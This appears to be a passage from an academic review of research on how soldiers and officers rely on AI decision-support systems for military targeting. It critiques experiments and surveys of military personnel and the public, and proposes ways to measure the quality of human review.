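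The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier trials, their first answer was already right in about 199 of the 258 trials with right advice. Of the remaining 59 or so mistakes, cadets corrected about 29, so on this rough estimate they rejected useful advice about half the time. By the same reckoning, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and cadets gave way in 20 of those cases, or 10 per cent. They would then have been much more willing to accept a correction than a mistake, which is a sign of good judgement.

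The civilians scored 52 per cent during practice. By the same calculation, they would have accepted about 20 per cent of useful corrections and given up about 35 per cent of their right answers. People are unlikely to prefer bad advice to good, so the practice score is probably a poor guide to how the civilians did later. Checking this requires the first answers from each trial.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that the two groups are equally averse, and that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both. Neither conclusion follows if a large share of the people counted as averse were initially right, and that share differs between the groups.

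### Whether training explains the difference

Cadets knew far more about AI than the civilians, with nearly twice the average score on the quiz. West Point also teaches them to match their confidence in a system to its tested accuracy, and their behaviour fits that aim. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in training, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human. For the civilians, neither the kind of adviser nor its training made a significant difference. (The paper elsewhere puts the cadets' overall rate of switching at 14 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the contrast between conditions is more reliable than the levels.)

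Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias could work (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The headline overstates the study's findings, because the researchers neither assigned training at random nor tested the same cadets before and after it. In the model of wrong-advice trials, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed the advice once the researchers controlled for membership of the West Point group. That counts against the simplest explanation, that cadets resisted bad advice because they knew more about AI, although the model might miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study. Many other differences between the groups could explain the cadets' resistance. The academy selects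 its students, and these cadets were answering a survey for their own course director. They all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also scored barely above chance in practice on a task with no time limit, which suggests that many of them had not understood it or were not trying very hard.

The dates also make it difficult to compare the cadets with the civilians, who took part in 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues answer that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person is probably still a beginner with AI. But according to Horowitz and Kahn's own curve, beginners who learn a little become more likely to follow an algorithm, and those who learn more become less likely to. A civilian sample from 2025 could therefore have made the cadets look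 better or worse.

### Australian trainees and labels on a screen

Dobos and colleagues ran experiments with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long and showing a person. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

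Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit this finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

Confidence was not always justified, however. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees did much worse with the camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes), those for the sharper footage imply about 93 per cent correct decisions with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera, with other variables held at their averages. Accurate labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but there is no sign that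 they did. In the other set, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time in the sharper footage, so the labels could not have helped much.

This looks more like indifference to the software than careful weighing of its advice. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Armed forces might use such a warning to prevent automation bias, but it could also lead soldiers to ignore good information. The sample is small, though, and for the sharper rifle-and-camera clips, the margin of error for the effect of a correct label ranges from lowering the odds of a right decision by about a third to raising them by about half, compared with the average clip.

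### A replica targeting system in Israel

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the experiments closest to real targeting, published as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their earlier project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the technology's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

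Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers. According to Shereshevsky, they were more willing to approve when the intelligence came from the officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

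The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, attributes the change to "explainable AI" features, which help users see the basis for a recommendation. A reader who summarised the paper on the same blog described the added features as three items of source data for each strike scenario.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap. If each experiment compared two groups of about 500, a difference of six or seven percentage points could be statistically significant. A gap of that size would matter less in practice than one of 30 points, and officers could still be approving nearly everything from either source.

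Because the comparison was with human intelligence officers, "no automation bias" here means only that participants did not defer to software more than to people. They may have deferred too much to both. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's target file without reading it isn't showing automation bias, but this puts civilians near the target in much the same danger as unchecked trust in software would.

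Participants were less willing to rely on the software when many civilians might die, which is evidence against moral buffering, at least in this setting. If people used software to escape blame, they should have relied on it most in those cases. Perhaps participants expected others to judge them more harshly for trusting a machine. Their caution is welcome from a legal point of view, but the duty to take precautions is just as strong when a human officer recommends the strike.

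### Better judgement or more approvals

The abstract presents the effect of explanations as positive because they reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations people newly accept are sound.

Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. Without explanations, officers approve 70 strikes, 60 sound and 10 unsound. With explanations, they approve 80. If all ten additional approvals are sound, the officers are judging better, and the unsound share of approved strikes falls from 14 to 12.5 per cent. If all ten are unsound, that share rises to 25 per cent. The approval rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent in both cases, so the apparent reduction in aversion to the system's advice is the same.

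The gap between the two groups may have closed because explanations made participants more willing to approve the software's targets, or because the extra detail made them more critical of targets from human officers. These changes would have very different consequences for people living near the target.

Explanations can help an officer find mistakes. If a program lists the evidence for flagging a man as a suspect, such as a phone number and two addresses, the officer can check it and may notice that one address belongs to the man's brother. But three plausible details can also persuade the officer without proving anything, especially if the system selects only evidence that supports its conclusion. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, above all among people who know little about AI. They also cite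 a review that favours designs that prompt users to verify outputs independently.

To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to plant errors in some of the recommendations and count how many unsound strikes participants approved with and without explanations. A separate measure of thoughtfulness, such as the number of sources a participant opened, would also be useful, but it would not replace a measure of accuracy because participants could read more and still reach worse conclusions.

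The same reader of the Israeli paper reports that approval was also more common among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, the decision depended partly on who made it, and explanations that only raise approval would not correct for that.

### What the tasks leave out

In the aircraft task, participants make their own judgement before they see any advice, which protects them by giving them something to compare with the algorithm's answer. Analysts who use a targeting program lack this protection if, as Wood fears, they start from its recommendation. The cadets' results therefore show how often they abandoned a judgement they had already made, but provide little evidence about whether they would have formed one if they had seen the advice first.

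The task also makes advice easy to reject, because a bored participant who just confirms their first answer rejects any advice that contradicts it. In a headquarters where superiors are asking for targets, it is usually easiest to approve the advice. The same lack of effort could therefore look like algorithm aversion in a survey and automation bias in a targeting cell.

Half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and a cadet could have found the errors by checking it against the guide. A real system that erred that often would be of little use. The Israeli unit that used Lavender reportedly put its accuracy at 90 per cent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A soldier who has seen a program get hundreds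 of cases right may stop looking for mistakes, and ten trials are too few to build that much trust.

The survey was too short to tire anyone. The median cadet finished it in 12 minutes, whereas an officer might have to review 50 targets in an eight-hour shift. The cadets had no quota, no superior waiting for an answer and no colleagues to let down by refusing. They also knew that nobody would die. Some of these differences could make soldiers in the field more careful than the cadets were. Fatigue and quotas probably make them less careful, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

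The West Point experiment did not measure errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. When no advice arrived, participants just gave their first answer, so nobody could miss something because an algorithm had not flagged it. In the Australian clips, the person to watch was in plain view. Omission may matter more in targeting than in either task, because a commander cannot reject a recommendation that never arrives. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. The software has narrowed the choice before the commander considers it. A commander who is averse to algorithms might refuse to strike that building and still never learn about the others.

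The Israeli results seem hard to reconcile with the account of the officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may have, but the results and the officer's account could also both be accurate, because the experiment measured what people chose without pressure, whereas the officers in Gaza described working under rules and demands from their superiors. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an armed force's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from any individual's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. If officers only have to check that the target is male, their opinion of the software might not affect which targets they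 approve.

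## Surveys, interviews and case studies inside armed forces

Experiments leave out most of what an armed force adds to a decision, such as orders, deadlines, superiors and a unit's own habits. To study these more closely, some researchers have asked officers which systems they would trust, others have asked specialists how people ought to use such systems, and a few have watched a unit at work. Most of what they collected is opinion, and officers may not treat a program in an operations centre the way they said they would in a seminar room.

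### What senior American officers trust

Much of the survey evidence comes from one researcher, Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, people rate several invented examples whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. The participants were officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from the students of these colleges.

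Each officer read descriptions of nine versions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war, and rated each from "strong distrust" to "strong trust" on a five-point scale. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, the Modern War Institute essay in which Lushenko first presented the survey. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the main effects on that scale.

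| Change in the invented technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

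On the original scale, civilian deaths had an effect of about one and a quarter points and full autonomy about a third of a point. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those under shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust. It made little difference whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or France had it too.

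The officers' average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67). They seem to have wanted rules of some kind and cared less about who wrote them, although Lushenko emphasizes international oversight.

The large effect of civilian deaths is hard to interpret because the officers knew how many people the technology had killed when they rated it, whereas a commander who approves a strike has only an estimate. The officers' low ratings partly reflect the bad outcome. One officer wrote of accepting civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers", which is a cruder test than proportionality.

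The scenario also doesn't match the article's conclusion, which is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as those political and military leaders make about escalating or ending a war. The officers read about a technology for strikes, intelligence collection, protection or relaying communications, not software that advises leaders on strategy. In the earlier essay, Lushenko presented the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The article argues that officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war, and invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with a strategic scenario. That is reasonable, but until someone does so, the survey is evidence only about battlefield technology.

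### Supporting systems they distrust

Another of Lushenko's experiments, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), gives some reason to think that the level of war matters. Lushenko divided officers at the same two colleges into five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a description that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with trust in this fifth group, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight.

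Lushenko calls the use of AI to make tactical decisions under machine oversight "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs the soldiers. Officers' support for it was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that they do not like. In a later podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, Lushenko attributed the result to a message from senior military leaders that such technology will change warfare.

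This may not be much of a paradox, since an officer can want the army to have a weapon and still want it tested thoroughly first. But if officers will back a system they distrust, their distrust is a poor guide to what they will do when it arrives. An officer could sincerely tell a researcher that the targeting software is unreliable, then approve its recommendations all night because the unit's procedures leave no time for anything else.

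In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

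Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, start from the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, warned on a podcast against deferring to people who grew up with digital technology, because being used to a technology is different from understanding it. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, added that a survey of people's trust in a machine does not establish whether the machine deserves that trust.

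The cadets in the West Point aircraft task did better than this might suggest, since they followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The two results are compatible, because Lushenko's survey compares trainees with their elders and the West Point task compares cadets with the public. They still have different policy implications. At West Point, cadets changed their answers more readily for a well-tested adviser, whereas the trainees in Lushenko's survey would accept more errors in return for success. The aircraft task did not reward cadets for accepting errors. A future experiment could do so, for instance by giving points for each target hit.

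Civilian harm had the largest effect in the war college survey, and personnel in the Israeli experiment whose abstract Schneier reprinted were likewise most reluctant to rely on the software when collateral damage would be high. Lushenko also found that officers with more education trusted AI less, which fits the upper end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. However, Lushenko goes too far in treating the conjoint results as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, because these officers never received a recommendation to defer to.

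### The public in nine countries

Governments also have to consider what voters will accept. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

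| Level of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

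In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system lowest. Still, only the British average for that system (3.89) fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Jungherr and colleagues incorrectly give the midpoint as 3.5.

General opinions about AI predicted the answers best. For each additional point on a scale of how much respondents thought AI benefits society, support for its military use rose by 0.45 points, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together, though it predicted opposition to the autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Perhaps they thought their country needed something so powerful, but Jungherr and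 colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether this was the reason.

The low rating for the autonomous lethal system is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, since it means that people notice when the human is removed. The survey is much less informative about what the human should do. Software that suggests attack options and software that identifies targets are both decision support, so the second row of the table differs from the first mainly in that people use the software during combat. None of the six descriptions mentions how long anyone spends on a recommendation, how often the software is wrong or who might live near the target. A respondent who approved of AI identifying targets for air strikes may have imagined a careful analyst with an afternoon to check each one, and might answer differently about an officer with 20 seconds.

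Each combination of lethality and automation also appears only once, so its subject matter affects the comparison. Evacuating people sounds kinder than disrupting communications, whatever the level of automation. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three narrower experiments on the American public. They varied the level of autonomy and measured, among other things, how much people blame a drone operator when a mistake kills civilians, which is closer to the problem of responsibility.

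In the nine-country survey, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so two Germans typically differed far more than the average German differed from the average American. But the survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have recent experience of these systems in war, or India, Japan, South Korea or Turkey.

### Forty-nine specialists

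Forty-nine specialists helped the AutoPractices Project draw up its toolkit, which contains the three-part definition of human agency. According to Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, participants answered an open-ended online questionnaire, gave one-to-one interviews, or did both between October 2024 and March 2025. The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes and discussed a draft with participants at two workshops, one online in May 2025 and one in person in June. Participants also reviewed the draft toolkit.

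The result is a list of 54 recommended practices. Some are familiar from other military equipment, such as independent testing that does not rely on the seller's claims. Others would change the daily work of a targeting cell:

- Commanders would limit the overall speed of decision-making where the risk is high.
- The screen would show which pieces of data had turned someone into a target.
- Designers would offer several courses of action and avoid nudging the user towards one.
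- Systems would record information during use, as an aircraft's black box does.

After reviewing proposed uses of decision support, CSET similarly recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and an officer in each unit to document errors and harm.

These are informed opinions about what should work, and nobody in the project tested them. The Israeli experiment gives a reason to test at least one of them, showing the data behind a target. Explanations made participants less reluctant to rely on the software, but it is not clear that they led participants to approve fewer unsound strikes.

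The toolkit also cannot count as evidence that experts want stronger human agency, because the project started from that aim. The team also listed the themes it expected before collecting any answers. Nadibaidze says this list did not dictate the analysis. Some of the final eight themes, such as feedback between users and developers, were indeed new, but at least four were already on the list in much the same form, including training, testing and human responsibility.

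The team chose participants for their expertise and included lawyers, engineers, academics, campaigners, and serving and former military personnel from every inhabited continent. It did not publish how many came from each group, because participants might have disagreed with its categories. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 49 had worked in a targeting cell. The 37 who agreed to be named include several scholars who have argued publicly about human control, such as Jessica Dorsey, Adam Hepworth and Nathan Wood, so the toolkit is not independent support for the views they have published elsewhere.

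Eleven of the project's 54 recommendations concern the period before anyone develops a system, and only six concern the two stages in which headquarters and officers use it. The project concludes from the participants' focus on early stages that those stages are especially important. But the participants may have focused on them because most knew more about policy and design than about working in a headquarters. The project's list of groups does not mention people who have lived under air strikes, whose knowledge Williams says has been ignored in the debate.

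### Twenty people and two thousand

Emelia Probasco of CSET is one of the few outsiders who have been allowed to watch a unit use targeting software. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she and a research team studied how the 18th Airborne Corps, an American formation that deploys at short notice, helped to develop the Maven Smart System. They interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The Corps improved Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops rehearsed the whole process from finding a practice target to firing live rounds at it.

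The study's best-known claim is that the Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. The cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the Corps used roughly 20 people.

Probasco does not define "performance" here or cite a source for the comparison. It could mean the time from spotting a target to firing at it, or the number of targets in a day. Either would measure speed, and a cell can work quickly and still make targeting errors. American aircraft carried out about 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, and Human Rights Watch later found that none had killed its intended target.

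The two figures may not cover the same roles either. The 20 people worked in the cell, whereas the 2,000 may include everyone who supported the earlier one. Maven also relied on people outside the cell. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, contributed software, one contractor tested it continuously, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Software has probably replaced some of the other 1,980 people, and company staff have probably replaced others. The settings also differed, because practice targets have no civilians nearby and the enemy in an exercise is not trying to deceive anyone.

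The comparison suggests that far fewer people in uniform now look at each target. That could be harmless if the software has taken over routine work such as collecting data and passing on requests for permission, which Probasco describes as inefficient and error-prone when done by hand. It would matter much more if some of the 2,000 used to raise doubts about targets. The study does not describe what those people did.

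Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to make them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people looked at every target. The Army may intend to spread the work over many more people, but the goal does not specify who would do it.

The study also contains some of the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever software recommends. Many were sceptical of the software at first. Later, when operators noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off. When they noticed that a change in the weather was affecting an algorithm, they worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers understood the system well enough to doubt it and had the power to act on their doubts. Their actions are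 also better evidence than survey answers.

They had unusual advantages, however. Mistakes show up quickly in an exercise because the organisers know where the practice targets are, whereas in a war a unit may never learn that it struck the wrong house. The developers were also close by and updated the software every 90 days. The Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a formal programme, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive* (2026), so more of its future users may have had no part in building it.

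### Who lets researchers in

CSET describes its work with the 18th Airborne as a joint project, and Probasco set out to learn from a success. The people she interviewed had built the system and were proud of it. Their accounts may still be true, but a unit whose software had failed, or whose officers approved everything, would have had little reason to invite researchers to watch.

The testimony from Gaza probably has the opposite bias, because it comes from officers who spoke without permission. Comparing the careful American operators with the hurried Israeli ones therefore means comparing people who volunteered to describe a success with whistleblowers, and an exercise with a war. The two armies may differ, but these sources aren't enough to show it.

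Interviews by independent scholars could correct some of this. The sociologist Anthony King has used them to study what he calls digital targeting. He argues that armed forces have so far used AI mainly to process intelligence for the people who choose targets, and much less to replace them. Interviews are good at showing what people consider a competent way to work, which is evidence the practice account requires, but they are weaker at showing how often people work that way. Someone who helped to set up a system will tend to describe how it should run, and may not have seen a tired officer approve the last targets of a shift.

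None of these surveys included Russian or Chinese officers, and the nine-country survey covers the Chinese public but not the Russian public. Outside researchers studying these two militaries rely mainly on official statements, military journals, procurement notices and state media. Such documents can show what a military wants to build and how its theorists think about command, but an article praising human judgement, like the Pentagon's directive, is not a record of practice. Most of what researchers have learned directly from soldiers about AI and targeting comes from the United States, Israel and Australia, which is a narrow base for claims about what armed forces in general regard as enough control.

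## Unanswered questions about how armed forces use decision support, and how to study them

Much of the missing evidence may already be on military servers. A program that shows an officer a recommended target can easily record when the officer opened the file, what else they looked at and when they approved the strike. Such records would answer some of the open questions, but others require experiments on teams, tests repeated over months or slow work on diplomatic papers.

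### How long reviewers take, and how often they overrule the software

The agency account depends heavily on how much time officers have to deliberate, because an officer without that time fails one of its three conditions. In the anonymous accounts from Gaza, the time spent on each target ranges from 20 seconds to five hours, and the Israeli military has published no rejection rate. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026). Outsiders cannot test that claim without review records.

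A useful log needs more than two timestamps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for civilian software, would record the original output, the changes a person made, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. It also has a field for whether the person refined the decision or replaced it. In a targeting cell, a simple count of changes would treat an officer who refines a recommendation by moving the aim point ten metres to spare a clinic's wall the same as one who replaces it by taking the targeted house off the list.

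Even a full log cannot show how many bad recommendations a targeting unit missed. Many airports partly solve a similar problem with scanners that insert fictional weapons into images of real luggage, so supervisors can count how many the screeners catch. A targeting unit could plant false recommendations during exercises, or in a live system that removes them before anyone can order a strike. Suppose the unit rejects 30 of 1,000 real recommendations and catches 70 per cent of the planted errors. If all 30 rejections were correct and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, there were about 43 bad recommendations, and the unit missed about 13 of them.

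Current American proposals would produce only part of this. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews six Senate bills. One, from Senator Mark Kelly, requires the Pentagon to keep records relating to targeting decisions. None of the six specifies how much time a reviewer needs, and few require anyone to report over-reliance. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records mainly describe what the machine did, and might look the same whether the reviewer took ten seconds or an hour.

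People can also overrule a correct warning. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If that reporting is accurate, investigators need to know who saw the warnings and what reason they gave for going ahead. They could not learn this from an average review time.

### Whether rules matter more than individual bias

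If standing procedures shape outcomes more than personal bias does, control is mainly a property of the organisation, as Ekelhof argues, and training individual officers to resist automation bias will achieve little. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the political scientist Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis describe how bias can pass from people into procedures. An organisation cuts the time it allows for checks, and staff come to see the checks as redundant or have no chance to make them.

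The experiments on soldiers mostly tested people one at a time, without the rules they would follow in a unit. In Gaza, the rules and the pace changed at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

A simple calculation gives some reason to expect that rules matter a great deal. Suppose a program scores people and flags those above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.9, it flags 100 people, 10 of them wrongly. At 0.7, it flags 300, 75 of them wrongly. Reviewers who catch half the mistakes would miss 5 in the first case and about 38 in the second. To miss only 5 at the lower cut-off, they would have to catch 70 of the 75, or 93 per cent, which would take extraordinarily good reviewers.

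A team experiment could test this on people. Cells of four officers would process the same files, with one acting as commander and one as legal adviser. Researchers would randomly assign each cell a rule requiring either one or two sources for each target, and would also vary whether a target lapses or goes forward when time runs out. Each officer would first take an individual test of how readily they follow advice. If cells with loose rules approve far more unsound strikes regardless of who is in them, the organisational account gains support. If cautious officers approve few unsound strikes under either set of rules, individual judgement matters more than that account suggests. The main difficulty is sample size, because the experiment compares cells and 240 officers make only 60 of them.

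Records from real units could supplement the experiment. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, and researchers could compare decisions before and after each change. But commanders probably loosen settings when the fighting gets worse, and worse fighting also affects the results. It would be better to compare cases just above and below a threshold. The Israeli program showed a building in green when an estimated 25 per cent or less of its residents remained, and buildings at 24 and 26 per cent can hardly have differed otherwise. A sharp fall in strikes between those two figures would mean that officers were following the threshold, while a gradual fall as the percentage rose would suggest that they were weighing the estimate.

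Researchers would also need to know what the rules were, and the paperwork may not record them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a hypothetical targeting program and finds that the Pentagon's process for buying software requires no dedicated document on human oversight. A program could therefore reach a headquarters without written limits on its use or a specified way to override it.

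### Whether software increases the number of strikes

The argument that AI removes a practical restraint on war holds only if commanders would have ordered fewer strikes without AI. If they would have, good control over each strike is not enough, and someone also has to control the number of strikes.

The war with Iran shows how difficult this is to establish. According to Just Security, the more than 1,000 targets selected in the first 24 hours were ten times what American staff could process before Maven. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes, or 425 a day, and called the pace nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. Just Security adds that nobody can definitively conclude that AI made this pace possible. The tenfold figure is for targets processed, not strikes carried out. Large campaigns also predate the software. In 1991 the coalition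 against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks, although many of the aircraft carried no bombs.

Researchers don't know how many strikes the same commanders would have ordered in the same war without the program. Nobody can observe that directly, but armies rarely give new software to every unit on the same day, so researchers can compare units that have it with units still waiting. For example, two formations might each carry out 20 strikes a week. One receives the software and rises to 50, while the other is still waiting and rises to 35 because the war has intensified. The first rose by 30 and the second by 15, so the estimated effect of the software is 15 strikes a week.

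The estimate holds only if strike counts in the two units would have followed the same trend without the software. An army may well give the software first to the unit that expects the hardest fighting, which would make the effect look too large. The first unit might also pass its surplus targets to the second, which would make the effect look too small. Strike counts from several months before the software arrived would help reveal the first problem, and a record of where each target originated would help with the second.

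Breakdowns allow another comparison, because their timing is closer to accidental. If a server fails for two days and nominations halve but strikes continue as before, the unit had a backlog and the software was not setting the pace of strikes. If strikes also fall, the software probably was setting the pace. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's tools. If headquarters replaced them with another company's model, a similar comparison would show the difference between the models, not the effect of having one.

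All these designs need separate counts of targets nominated, approved and struck, with dates. Outsiders can estimate the number struck from satellite images and local reports, but only the armed force has the counts of targets nominated and approved.

### Whether skill and vigilance decline over months of use

An officer might meet every condition of the agency account in the first week and fail them by the sixth month. The experiments were far too short to detect such a change.

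Researchers would have to separate the loss of skill, meaning the ability to do the work without the program, from the loss of vigilance, meaning the readiness to notice when the program is wrong. Osonde Osoba, who took part in Erskine's project, argues that losing skills comes with useful specialisation. An analyst who no longer measures vehicles on a photograph by hand may have become better at judging whether a target file makes sense.

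Vigilance matters most when a program's performance suddenly drops. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Later versions have presumably improved, but an analyst who has learned to trust a program in dry weather still has to notice when snow changes its accuracy.

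Researchers could test the same analysts before the software arrives and again after one, three, six and twelve months, with the software switched off for part of each later test. A second group would practise the manual method every week. If only the first group gets worse, lack of practice is the likely cause. Soldiers change posts often, so the researchers would have to follow those who leave. Otherwise, the later tests would cover only those who stayed, who are an unusual group.

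Using existing routines could make this research easier to carry out. The unit certification that CSET recommends would provide repeated measurements if the tests stayed comparable and units shared their results with data scientists. However, units will be most alert when they expect examiners, so planting errors during ordinary shifts would measure vigilance better. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill also includes a proposal by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton to have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills.

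The software also changes during the study. If analysts catch 80 per cent of errors in the first month and 60 per cent in the sixth, while the program's errors fall from 10 in every 100 recommendations to 4, the analysts have become less vigilant but the number of errors they miss per 100 recommendations has fallen from 2 to 1.6. The unit is safer in ordinary use, but more exposed if an enemy works out how to deceive the program. Researchers could separate the change in vigilance from the change in software by keeping one old version of the program for testing.

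### Whether practice changes negotiating positions, or the reverse

Bode and Huelss's account needs evidence that what armed forces do affects what their diplomats accept. American forces used Maven on a large scale from the end of February 2026, and in September American diplomats helped to remove from the Geneva text the requirement that people review targets identified by AI. This sequence seems to fit the account, but the same political leadership may have caused both the way forces used AI and the position in Geneva. Liang reports that on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

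Researchers can use process tracing to test such explanations within a single case. They work out in advance which documents and sequences of events they would expect to find if each explanation were true, and then look for them. The Geneva experts have a mandate for 2027 and 2028, so scholars could publish their predictions before the talks resume. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Explanation | What should appear, and when | What would count against it |
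|---|---|---|
| Practice shapes positions | Delegates' instructions for 2027 cite existing review routines; a state's wording changes within a year after its procedures do | Positions change in 2027 while procedures stay as they were in 2026 |
| Positions shape practice | If the experts agree on wording by the end of 2028, manuals and training courses adopt it by 2030 and cite it | Manuals already contained the wording in 2026, or still lack it in 2030 |
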